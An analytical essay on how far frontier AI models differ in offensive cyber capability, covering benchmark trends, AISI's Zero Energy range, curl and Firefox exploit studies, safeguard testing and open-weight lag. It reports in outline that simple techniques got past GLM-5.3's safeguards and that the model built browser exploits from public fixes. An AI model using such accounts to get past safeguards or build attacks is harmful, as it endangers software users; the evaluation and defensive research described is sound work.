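*How good is Mythos?*, an analysis on the blog Point Estimate, appeared in early May, before AISI's results for the newer checkpoint. It used only public numbers that allowed a comparison with released models. For each cyber test with enough history, it converted the best scores before Mythos Preview into log odds (the logarithm of passes divided by failures) and fitted a straight line to them over time. It then calculated when that line would have reached Mythos Preview's score.

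Across the tests, Mythos Preview was a median of 0.75 months ahead of the trend, and GPT-5.5 was 1.36 months ahead. Even at the 90th percentile, the optimistic end of the range, the leads were only 2.6 and 4.8 months respectively. The analysis also played down the first completion of "The Last Ones", since Opus 4.6 had completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best run. GPT-5.5 cost a quarter to a fifth as much per token, so it might have outperformed Mythos Preview on an equal budget.

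Most of this rests on results from the early checkpoint, including AISI's puzzles and a Microsoft test of writing rules to detect attacks, on which Mythos Preview was almost exactly on trend. A comment under *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that CyberGym is an exception, since Mythos Preview's score there seems to come from the version Anthropic launched. CyberGym also has 1,507 tasks, so a small sample can't explain the near-tie of 83.1% to 81.8%.

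Saturation could still explain why the two models score so close together on CyberGym. Point Estimate treated CyberGym as a test with room for higher scores, whereas Epoch AI suspects that the best models have already reached its practical maximum. Epoch AI's official adjustment, which sets the maximum at 95%, only increases the gap between the two models from 0.09 to 0.12 units of log odds. If the real maximum were 85%, the gap would be 0.54 units.

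Two pieces of evidence suggest the maximum is that low. Epoch AI cites an Anthropic finding that frontier models crash the program in more than 95% of the tasks if any flaw counts, so most of their failures come from triggering the wrong flaw. Scores also hardly rose afterwards, and later in the year GLM-5.3 beat newer Claude and GPT models with only 84.5%.

Even if the near-tie is accurate, it concerns causing crashes, and the two models could still be far apart at turning crashes into attacks.

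### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI published its Cyber-ECI in June. Like the general ECI, it combines benchmark scores into an estimate of each model's ability, in this case using about fifteen cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI then draws a straight line through the progress since early 2025 and measures how far ahead of that line a model is.

The partners' version of Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5. Epoch AI says the two models appeared tied in April because some testers had used the early checkpoint and many of the tests available then were nearly saturated.

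Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, which people sometimes misquote as its lead over OpenAI. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead of the trend and came out half a month later, when the trend line was slightly higher, so the gap between the two models is about three and a half months (7 − 3 − 0.5). If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the probability that Mythos Preview was the more capable model is roughly 90%.

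Much of the jump comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges and SCONE-Bench. SCONE-Bench is Anthropic's own test, built from 405 programs for handling cryptocurrency that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Epoch AI entered 100% for Mythos Preview there because Anthropic had said that the model exploited every flaw it tried. But the index leaves out the three completions of "Cooling Tower" because AISI did not publish the average number of steps.

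ExploitGym is the best of the four benchmarks for comparing these two models, because it is large and people from both companies worked on it. Wang and colleagues report that both models solved the same 91 tasks. Mythos Preview alone solved another 66, and GPT-5.5 alone solved another 29. If the models were equally good, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons.

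The lead is uneven, though. The following counts are successes on the assigned flaw.

| Software | Mythos Preview, protections off | GPT-5.5, protections off | Mythos Preview, protections on | GPT-5.5, protections on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 107 | 71 | 25 | 10 |
| V8 (part of the Chrome browser) | 38 | 27 | 17 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 12 | 22 | 3 | 8 |

GPT-5.5 did better on the kernel, and Wang and colleagues consider success there an especially important sign of advanced ability. But there were so few successes that the kernel result could be luck. Mythos Preview also had a file of instructions that the other models did not have, which may have helped it.

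Point Estimate and Epoch AI reached different answers, 0.75 and 7 months, partly because ExploitBench and ExploitGym were too new for Point Estimate's analysis. The way of combining tests also matters. If a model is 0, 0, 1, 9 and 12 months ahead on five tests, its median lead is 1 month and its average lead is 4.4. A median protects against one freak result, but it also ignores the size of a lead that shows up on only a minority of the tests, which is what Anthropic's supporters say happened here.

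### What seven months means in task length

AISI's estimates of task length make these leads more concrete. They measure how long a human expert would need for the self-contained hacking problems that a model solves 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February, before Mythos Preview, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

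At that rate, a model 7 months ahead of the trend can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long as expected for its date (2^(7/4.7)). Epoch AI's interval of 3 to 13 months corresponds to 1.6 to 6.8 times. The three and a half months between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 correspond to a factor of about 1.7.

This conversion assumes that a month of progress on Epoch AI's index, which mostly tests exploit building, equals a month on AISI's tasks, which also cover other skills. It also assumes that task length keeps growing at a steady exponential rate. With AISI's older doubling time of eight months, the factor for seven months falls from 2.8 to 1.8.

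AISI could not check these factors directly because its tasks were too easy for both models. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and did the same on the sixth once AISI lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI says both models substantially exceeded the old trend, but its tasks were too short to measure by how much or to determine which model exceeded it more.

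### Whether Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws

Anthropic had claimed a leap in finding flaws as well as exploiting them, but the evidence on finding them is much weaker. Serious flaws disclosed at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, according to Epoch AI. Mozilla credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 of the 423 Firefox security bugs fixed in April.

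A better model would produce such a rise, but so would more searching. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme. An increase of 262% means 3.6 times as many flaws. If organisations searched three times as much and each search found 20% more flaws, the total would rise by about that much, mostly because of the extra searching. Nobody has published how much these organisations spent on searching before and after April, so the two causes can't be separated.

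The security company XBOW compared the models directly on its own private tests. It reported that the odds of finding a flaw were about 11 to 1 for Mythos Preview and 7.5 to 1 for GPT-5.5, or success rates of roughly 92% and 88%. Mythos Preview therefore missed almost a third fewer flaws. The Decoder reports that its advantage was greatest when it could read the source code. But XBOW also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. If a second attempt were independent of the first, GPT-5.5 would find almost 99% of the flaws in two attempts. The real figure would be lower because a model tends to miss the same hard flaws again, but the example shows how a modest lead per attempt can disappear when both models have the same budget.

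#### The curl scans

The best-known evidence against a leap comes from the networking software curl. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), by curl's lead developer, describes a scan in May that reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His security team agreed with one, of low severity, and found that three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. The scan also listed about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl and probably a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities.

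Stenberg concluded that the hype about the model was "primarily marketing", though he noted that curl was only one codebase and that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find. Defenders of Mythos Preview expanded on the second point, arguing that curl had very few bugs left to find.

Later findings have weakened that defence. In June, AISLE (2026), a start-up that sells an AI system for finding flaws, announced six more vulnerabilities in curl. One was the oldest ever reported in curl, so it was already in the code when Mythos Preview scanned it. In late August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security could find nothing more. AISLE then sent him 29 reports, and within days his team confirmed six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity (Fort, 2026, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*).

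AISLE has an obvious interest in this comparison, but curl's own maintainers confirmed the flaws. The result shows that the software around a model and the effort put into the search can matter more than having the newest model. It doesn't show that some other model is better than Mythos, because AISLE's product is a system that can use models from several companies, and neither side has said how much computing it used for each search.

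Anthropic's later scans support this too. In November, a scanning service it runs for open-source projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg says in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five and considered 36 ordinary bugs. Anthropic does not say which model the service uses, but its tools could evidently still find something in curl after the empty result in August.

#### AISLE's tests of small models

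AISLE also argued that finding the flaws Anthropic showcased never required a frontier model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reports that the company gave eight small or cheap models the piece of code containing a flaw that Mythos Preview had found in the operating system FreeBSD, and all eight spotted it. One of the eight also fully worked out the subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, and another worked out part of it.

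The models had a much easier job than Mythos Preview, because AISLE had already picked the right function out of an entire operating system, described its context and, for the OpenBSD flaw, hinted at what to consider. According to the LessWrong essay, another security company, Semgrep, tried to make the test more realistic by giving several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the right files but no hints. None of them found either flaw.

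AISLE's own follow-up exposed a bigger problem. AISLE gave six of the models the patched FreeBSD function three times each, and they still reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs. Three of the models did so every time. Their perfect record on the flawed version is therefore very weak evidence that they can detect the flaw, because a program that always answered "vulnerable" would have matched it.

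False alarms matter far more in a search than in a test on one function. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, one of which has a serious flaw, and a model finds that flaw but also wrongly flags a tenth of the sound functions. Somebody then has to check about 100 false reports to find the correct one. AISLE accepts this and says its own system exists to filter out such errors. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in discovery probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws are serious, since earlier models could already find a great many flaws.

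AISLE's record on real software is better evidence than its tests of small models. FreeBSD published eight security advisories in April 2026. Anthropic, using Claude, had found three of the flaws, and AISLE had found another three (Fort, *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*). Three flaws each are too few to rank the two, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody else could match Anthropic's ability.

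### What is left of each reading

The people who called the two models tied were right about hacking puzzles and reproducing known flaws, as far as the tests could measure them. They were probably also right that GPT-5.5 would find about as many flaws for the same money. They were wrong to extend this to exploit development, which the tests they relied on in April hardly measured, and to treat an early checkpoint as the finished model.

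Those who saw a lead were right about exploit development, where Mythos Preview clearly beat GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym as a whole and even more so on ExploitBench. But the best estimate of its lead in cyber ability is about three and a half months, well short of the six to 18 months Anthropic expected. Neither AISI's ranges nor the curl scans show that Mythos Preview was far ahead in every kind of hacking.

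This weakens the clustering argument. In April, two models had nearly the same scores on AISI's puzzles and on CyberGym, yet one was months ahead at the skill that had most worried its maker. That lead showed up only with new benchmarks and the right checkpoint, and it was already two months old when Epoch AI put the evidence together in June. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed Anthropic's best published ExploitGym score in September. By December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had also solved AISI's hardest range in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), but AISI had not yet tested any other company's models on it.

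## What a cyber test score says about real attacks

AISI reported on December 1, 2026, that OpenAI's two Astra models had succeeded on its hardest range, but this doesn't mean that they could break into a real company's network. A test score overstates that risk if the simulated target is easier than real ones, and understates it if the tester gives the model less time, money or help than an attacker would. The size of each error varies by model, so both can also distort comparisons between companies.

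### A network with no planted way in

The designers of earlier AISI ranges, such as "The Last Ones", deliberately left a weak route for the model to find. The new range, Zero Energy, has no such route. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the aim is to test whether a model can find and use a way into a company network whose design security experts have reviewed.

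The fictional company does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building the company's network with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate parts of the network, for corporate systems, management and research. The defences include signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on the computers. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login, and AISI gave it only the goal of gaining administrator control of the research part.

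| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs solved | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | – |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra stopped early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them with experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected the range to hold much longer.

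Twelve successes in 12 runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 100% for the model's true success rate on Zero Energy. The interval applies only to that network, so AISI would need to test the model on many different networks to estimate how often it would succeed elsewhere.

All three models came from OpenAI, so the result doesn't show whether Anthropic's or Google's best model would do better or worse on this range. AISI expects to test other companies' models in future. The result does show how much OpenAI's models improved between the release of Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, although AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

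Zero Energy is already so easy that success rate doesn't distinguish the two Astra models. The newer one took about a third as long as the older one and cost 40% as much. If another company's model also solves the range every time, time and cost will be the main ways to compare the models.

### Missing defenders and an unintended head start

Zero Energy had automated defences, but no security team was watching the network or responding to attacks. A typical successful run lasted 15 hours or more, which would have given a real team a long time to notice.

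If a team has a 5% chance of detecting and stopping an attack in each hour, an attack lasting 15.4 hours would succeed about 45% of the time (0.95¹⁵·⁴), and one lasting 42.6 hours about 11% of the time. The two Astra models have the same perfect record on the undefended range, but on this assumption the newer, faster one would succeed about four times as often against a defended network. The real difference might be smaller or larger, partly because a slow attack can be quieter than a fast one.

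AISI also misconfigured the network, which let the models reach internal systems without first breaking through other machines. They still had no passwords, but they effectively started like an attacker who already has a foothold. The result is therefore much better evidence that the models can take over a network from a foothold than that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

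The setup error also affects what the result shows about OpenAI's Critical threshold. AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's rating, particularly the condition that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-protected target from start to finish. The models did devise new methods without human help, but the error let them skip part of the attack's early stage.

Zero Energy differed from a real network in other ways. AISI turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well on simulated computers, and the software lacked security updates from September onwards. The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment. A larger network offers more ways in but takes longer to search, so it is unclear whether the small size made the test easier or harder than a real attack.

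UK AISI tried AI models on a test copy of its own research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. Through the exercise, it found several real problems, including a setting that would have let attackers impersonate other users. This shows that models can find weaknesses in cloud systems, but not how often they could turn those weaknesses into a complete attack.

A model can get a perfect score on AISI's hardest range and still fail against other targets. GPT-6 Astra solved none of the FrontierCyber challenges that Irregular had predicted would be the hardest.

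### Budgets, harnesses and human help

AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the models can probably do more than this range required. This is compatible with the caveats about defenders and the head start, which concern whether the models would succeed against other networks.

The token budget, or how much text a model may read and produce during a task, can greatly affect its score. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so at least half its runs would have failed under a limit of 50 million. At the median run's cost per token, the $50 run would have used about 22 million. AISI stopped models at 2.5 million tokens in its spring hacking puzzles. Under that limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would probably have failed Zero Energy every time and appeared no better than Sol.

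AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a joint study with Irregular that tested models released up to November 2025. AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens, and Irregular let models take 1,000 turns. Models could solve about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates were still rising at 50 million tokens, by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled.

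AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The token budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so the success rate rises by about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. If the pattern continued, 100 million tokens would bring the success rate to about 35%. The average run at the 50-million limit cost around $10, so an attacker with a valuable target would have little reason to stop at 2 million.

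A small token budget can also hide a gap between companies' models, because some models improve more than others when given extra tokens. In AISI's study, newer models gained more than older ones. Suppose two models both succeed on 30% of tasks with 10 million tokens, but one gains three percentage points each time the budget doubles and the other gains six. With 50 million tokens, they would score about 37% and 44%.

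A model that has made a fatal mistake may keep using tokens with no chance of success, so giving every model an enormous budget doesn't fully solve the problem. Irregular therefore suggests measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the budget is too small for most attempts to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra tokens go mostly to hopeless runs. Testers could compare models at the budget where each one's cost per success is lowest, which is closer to the choice an attacker would make.

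#### Better tools around the model

Many cyber tests run the model in a simple harness. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the harness for "The Last Ones" as a standard design, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using ordinary security tools. An attacker who spent months improving the harness might get much better results from the same model.

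After studying how people had misused its models, Anthropic expects harnesses to become the main difference between the most dangerous attackers and the rest. If so, ranking models in the same harness may not predict which model is involved in the worst attacks. A weaker model in a very good harness could do more damage than a stronger one in a basic harness. Similarly, AISLE's system found flaws in curl that Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools had missed.

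#### People working with models

AISI tested the models alone and did not measure how much they could help a human attacker. An expert could turn a failed run into a successful one by supplying a step the model can't manage, while a beginner might add nothing or even hinder the model.

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research institute RAND, reports that people who used the best chatbots of August 2025 did not do significantly better on hacking puzzles than people without them. Even with AI, hardly anyone solved the harder puzzles in eight hours. The researchers then gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. A person only had to give simple instructions and restart stuck processes.

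A conclusion from the first result that AI was of little use to attackers would have been out of date within months. The second result does not show that AI had made expertise unnecessary, because the puzzles had no defenders. Sperisen and colleagues also changed both the models and the way they were used, so their comparison cannot separate the improvement due to newer models from the improvement due to letting them act on their own.

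### What safeguards leave for users

The models in the Zero Energy test had their cyber safeguards turned off. OpenAI told The Guardian that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the company then launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk requests. Customers who want fewer restrictions have to pass additional vetting. The score of 12 out of 12 therefore measures the model's ability with safeguards off, and an ordinary customer should be able to get much less help with an attack.

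How much a model helps real attackers depends partly on how well its safeguards work. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested safeguards for Anthropic using simulated attackers. Simple techniques got past the safeguards of Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was comparing a competitor's model with its own, and other techniques might have worked on Claude. Still, a large difference is plausible, because people can run an open-weight model without the developer's filters.

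A less capable model can be more useful to an attacker if its safeguards are weaker. Suppose model A can complete 90% of a set of attacks, but its safeguards let through only 2% of attempts. Model B can complete 40% and has no safeguards. An attacker who tries once has a 1.8% chance of success with A and a 40% chance with B. Someone who can open many accounts might keep trying until A's safeguards fail, so the developer also has to detect repeated attempts. Vetting customers helps less if criminals can buy access from illegal resellers.

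A company's models could therefore get the best cyber scores and still contribute little to real attacks. Tests with safeguards off are the right way to compare what models can do. To compare the risks from the released versions, testers would need to repeat the tests with safeguards on and let skilled people try to bypass the safeguards.

Harm also depends on how defenders use the same abilities. Fasano and colleagues say that the organisations in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws before similar models reached attackers. They also say that defenders can benefit from GLM-5.3. Attackers can no longer use a flaw against anyone who has installed the fix for it.

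### GLM-5.3 and Firefox

GLM-5.3 is a good example of why a model behind the leaders can still matter. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry identifies it as the best open-weight model on the Cyber-ECI, six to seven months behind the closed models.

Developers often publish a security fix in a program's code some time before users receive it in an update. Meanwhile, attackers can study the fix to find the flaw in the version people are still using. Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into attacks on the Firefox browser, which has about 200 million users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model up to 48 hours to build an attack, using only information that was public when each Firefox version came out.

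The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. The attacks could have stolen files from a user who visited a malicious page, even if the user didn't click on anything. Epoch AI ran the experiments offline. It reported a previously unknown flaw that the model had used, and Mozilla fixed it in the next release. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, and neither Zhipu nor any other company providing the model blocked it.

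The $1,000 figure leaves out the cost of getting the system to work. Epoch AI spent a total of more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, or about $17,000 per version. Some of that paid for a realistic test environment and early experiments, which an attacker might not need to repeat. Even the higher figure is small compared with what criminals could gain from a flaw in a popular browser.

Similar attacks on Google Chrome all failed, although Epoch AI spent about another $100,000 on them. The same team had used the same model to attack six versions of another browser and succeeded on all six. Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might change the Chrome result. So far, though, the model's success has depended heavily on the target, and readers could not tell that from a single cyber score.

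A lead of six or seven months over GLM-5.3 doesn't protect Firefox users if GLM-5.3 is already good enough to build an attack. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart expect attacks of this kind to increase as stronger open-weight models come out. Software makers can keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, or ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, so an attack that takes a model two days to build could still work for several days, while one that takes two weeks would usually be too late.

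### More attacks, using old weaknesses

Reports of real attacks differ from the test results. On November 24, the NCSC described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that organisations in several sectors reported incidents involving software that lets AI agents carry out attacks. Security professionals originally built such software to test their clients' defences. The attackers combined it with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers.

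The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses exploited in the attacks were new, and that the agents' tools gave attackers no abilities they didn't already have. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks caused downtime, while others gave the attackers a foothold for later.

Three weeks earlier, the NCSC had seemed less sure that attacks were increasing. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers were finding and fixing far more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The two statements are consistent if attackers were using AI mainly on old weaknesses that organisations had failed to fix, rather than on newly discovered ones.

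If that is right, the abilities in which the leading companies' models differ most had little to do with this autumn's rise. An attacker who exploits a well-known weakness doesn't need a model that can invent new ways to break into a hardened network. Price and availability matter more, and a cheap open model can beat the leading model on both. But the evidence may be biased, because investigators can recognise a familiar attack more easily than a new one and so may be missing some of the most sophisticated uses of AI.

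After AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC nevertheless called on organisations to respond to *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability*. This is reasonable even if attackers have not yet used such abilities, because closed models may be only months ahead of models anyone can run, and an organisation that has neglected updates for years needs time to catch up.

### Evidence that would connect scores to harm

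The most direct improvement would be to add human defenders to the ranges. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, February 2025) said that hacking puzzles represented defensive monitoring poorly, which was one reason AISI had started building ranges. Nearly two years later, AISI's hardest range had automated protection but still no people responding to attacks. Human defenders are expensive, and because they differ in skill, testers would have to use the same team, or comparable teams, for every company's models. Testers could then report how often each model reached its goal before the defenders stopped it.

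Trials with people would measure how much a model adds to what attackers can already do. Researchers would randomly assign beginners and experts to work with or without a model, on the same targets and with the same time limit. If 20% of people succeed without the model and 40% with it, a trial needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Comparing two companies' models would require a separate group for each. If the models raised success to 40% and 45%, 80 people per group would be far too few to detect the difference between them.

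Incident data would show whether these abilities lead to harm. Developers can study the misuse of their own models, but the law firm Mishcon points out that Anthropic can't see attacks that use other companies' models. It adds that sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. A company may therefore report the most misuse only because it monitors its models most closely.

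Reports from victims cover all models, but a count of AI-assisted attacks can rise because criminals have switched tools. Investigators would need to record, where they can, which model an attacker used, whether it let the attacker do something they could not have done otherwise, and how much damage followed. They would also need the total number of attacks, with and without AI. GLM-5.3 came out in August and the NCSC saw attacks increase from September, but without these records nobody can tell how much of the increase was due to that model.

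## Unreleased models and how long a lead lasts

A benchmark score describes a released model at the time of the test. A company's lead also depends on its unreleased models and on how long its rivals need to catch up. Catch-up times are easier to study than unreleased models because Epoch AI's ECI data go back to 2023.

### How long past leaders stayed ahead

The table lists six models that each had the highest ECI when released, and shows how many days passed before another company released a model that scored at least as high. The scores come from Epoch AI's data as of September 1, 2026. The last column gives the number of days if the leader's score is set to each end of its 90% interval.

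| Leader | Released | Points ahead of best rival | First rival to match it | Days | Range in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 14, 2023 | 16.5 | Claude 3 Opus | 352 | 148–560 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 17, 2024 | 7.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 | 69–104 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 16, 2025 | 2.4 | Gemini 3 Pro | 216 | 50–216 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 7, 2025 | 3.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 | – |
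| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 18, 2025 | 2.8 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 23 | 23 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 23, 2026 | 5.8 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 47 to over 131 |

GPT-4 scored 126.2, and no rival matched it until Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 almost a year later. That 0.3-point margin is tiny compared with the uncertainty in GPT-4's score, whose interval is about nine points wide. If GPT-4's true score was at the bottom of that interval, Anthropic's Claude Instant caught up within five months, but if it was at the top, no rival caught up for 18 months. GPT-4's 16.5-point lead is over Meta's LLaMA, but the data begin in January 2023, so a model from 2022 may have been closer.

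The o3 row is even more sensitive to small changes in the scores. xAI's Grok 4 came out 84 days after o3 and scored 0.15 points lower, so in the table OpenAI's lead lasts seven months, until the release of Gemini 3 Pro. In an earlier set of ECI scores, which Epoch AI used in May 2026, Grok 4 was 0.16 points ahead of o3, which would shorten the lead to less than three months. Gemini 3 Pro beat o3 by six points, so Google had probably passed o3's level internally some time before November.

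GPT-5's score has no interval because Epoch AI uses it to fix the scale, but the date a rival overtook it is more certain. Gemini 3 Pro's whole interval lies above GPT-5's score, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best rival released between the two, scored three points below GPT-5. All the ranges treat the rivals' scores as exact, so they understate the uncertainty.

Even with these errors, leads have become shorter, partly because progress is faster. At the old rate of 6 points a year, GPT-4's 352-day lead equaled about 5.8 points. At the newer rate of 14 points a year, GPT-5.5 Pro's 47-day lead equaled 1.8. The lead therefore shrank by a factor of more than seven in time but only about three in points.

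The size of a lead was a poor guide to how long it lasted. GPT-5.5 Pro was 5.8 ECI points ahead of the best public rival, equivalent to five months by the usual conversion, but Anthropic caught up in less than two months. GPT-5.5 Pro may never have been ahead of Anthropic's best model, because Anthropic had given its partners Mythos Preview 16 days before GPT-5.5 Pro came out. Mythos Preview isn't in these ECI data.

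### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months and 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11) between January 1 and May 28, 2026. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points should take almost seven months. The four-month estimate is shorter mainly because Epoch AI used a lenient rule to measure the lag in months.

For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and measured the lag back to the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated both models' scores. If the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch AI counted it as having plausibly caught up. It then averaged the lags over all the days. The gap in points is the difference between the leading model's score and the best open-weight model's score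 each day.

On May 28, for example, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 points. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level 191 days earlier, but by only 1.9 points, which may not be a significant difference. If it isn't, the lag starts from a later, better model and is shorter. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. Under the lenient rule, noisier data make open-weight models look more up to date.

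The remaining difference between six and seven months is not surprising, because the 14-point rate is an average over nearly two years, while the best score rises in jumps when new models come out.

Raschka updated the estimate to December, using an index from Artificial Analysis that keeps the same scale over time. Claude Fable 5.2 led on December 3 with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached about three months earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 and was about six months behind.

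These lags also depend on the index. Raschka puts DeepSeek's R1 at 130 days behind when it was released in January 2025, level with a model from September 2024. On the ECI, R1 scored almost four points higher than o1-preview, OpenAI's best-known model from that September, and the first closed model to match R1 was o1, released only 34 days before it.

The estimated lag also depends on which benchmarks are used. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones. If developers of open-weight models tune them to public tests, the longer figure is closer to the truth. Barry found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, which is also longer than Epoch AI's general estimate.

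Mozilla fitted separate trends to METR's data on the length of tasks that open-weight and closed models can complete. Open-weight models were 4.4 months behind closed models, but their task length doubled every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. At the closed models' growth rate, a 4.4-month lag means closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. That projection is doubtful because both trends are short and the closed leaders could speed up.

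#### A gap that closes and reopens

The gap between models may widen and narrow in a cycle even when its average is steady. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that a leading laboratory jumps ahead when it finds a new approach, and that others then work out what it did and catch up. The analysis divides the history into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and uses different benchmarks for each, because the old ones no longer distinguish between the models.

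In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B became the first open-weight model to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had become available to developers about 17 months earlier. In the reasoning era, a new version of R1 matched OpenAI's first reasoning model after 8.5 months. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open-weight models take to catch up halves with each era.

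The halving of catch-up time depends on treating Opus 4.5 as the start of the last era. GPT-5.2 scored higher on the benchmarks used in that analysis, and an open-weight model took six months to pass it, which is 70% of the previous catch-up time rather than half. Three eras are also too few to establish a rule, especially since their boundaries were drawn in hindsight.

Cloutier and colleagues measure how long it takes to match the model that began an era, and by then the leaders have usually released newer models. When the new R1 matched OpenAI's first reasoning model in May 2025, OpenAI had already released o3. Cloutier and colleagues also admit that they still use Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their composite.

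The idea of a cycle still helps explain how gaps can shrink for months and then suddenly grow. If it is right, a small gap late in an era is a poor guide to the size of the next jump. Sacks saw the close scores of August 2025 as evidence against a runaway leader, but they could also have come at the end of a cycle.

### What companies hold back

The table measures leads between release dates, but companies have their models before they release them. Cloutier and colleagues say that OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. They estimate that Fable came out 114 days after Mythos's training ended, which they guess was in mid-February. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it 117 days later.

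These delays affect a lead only if the companies' delays differ:

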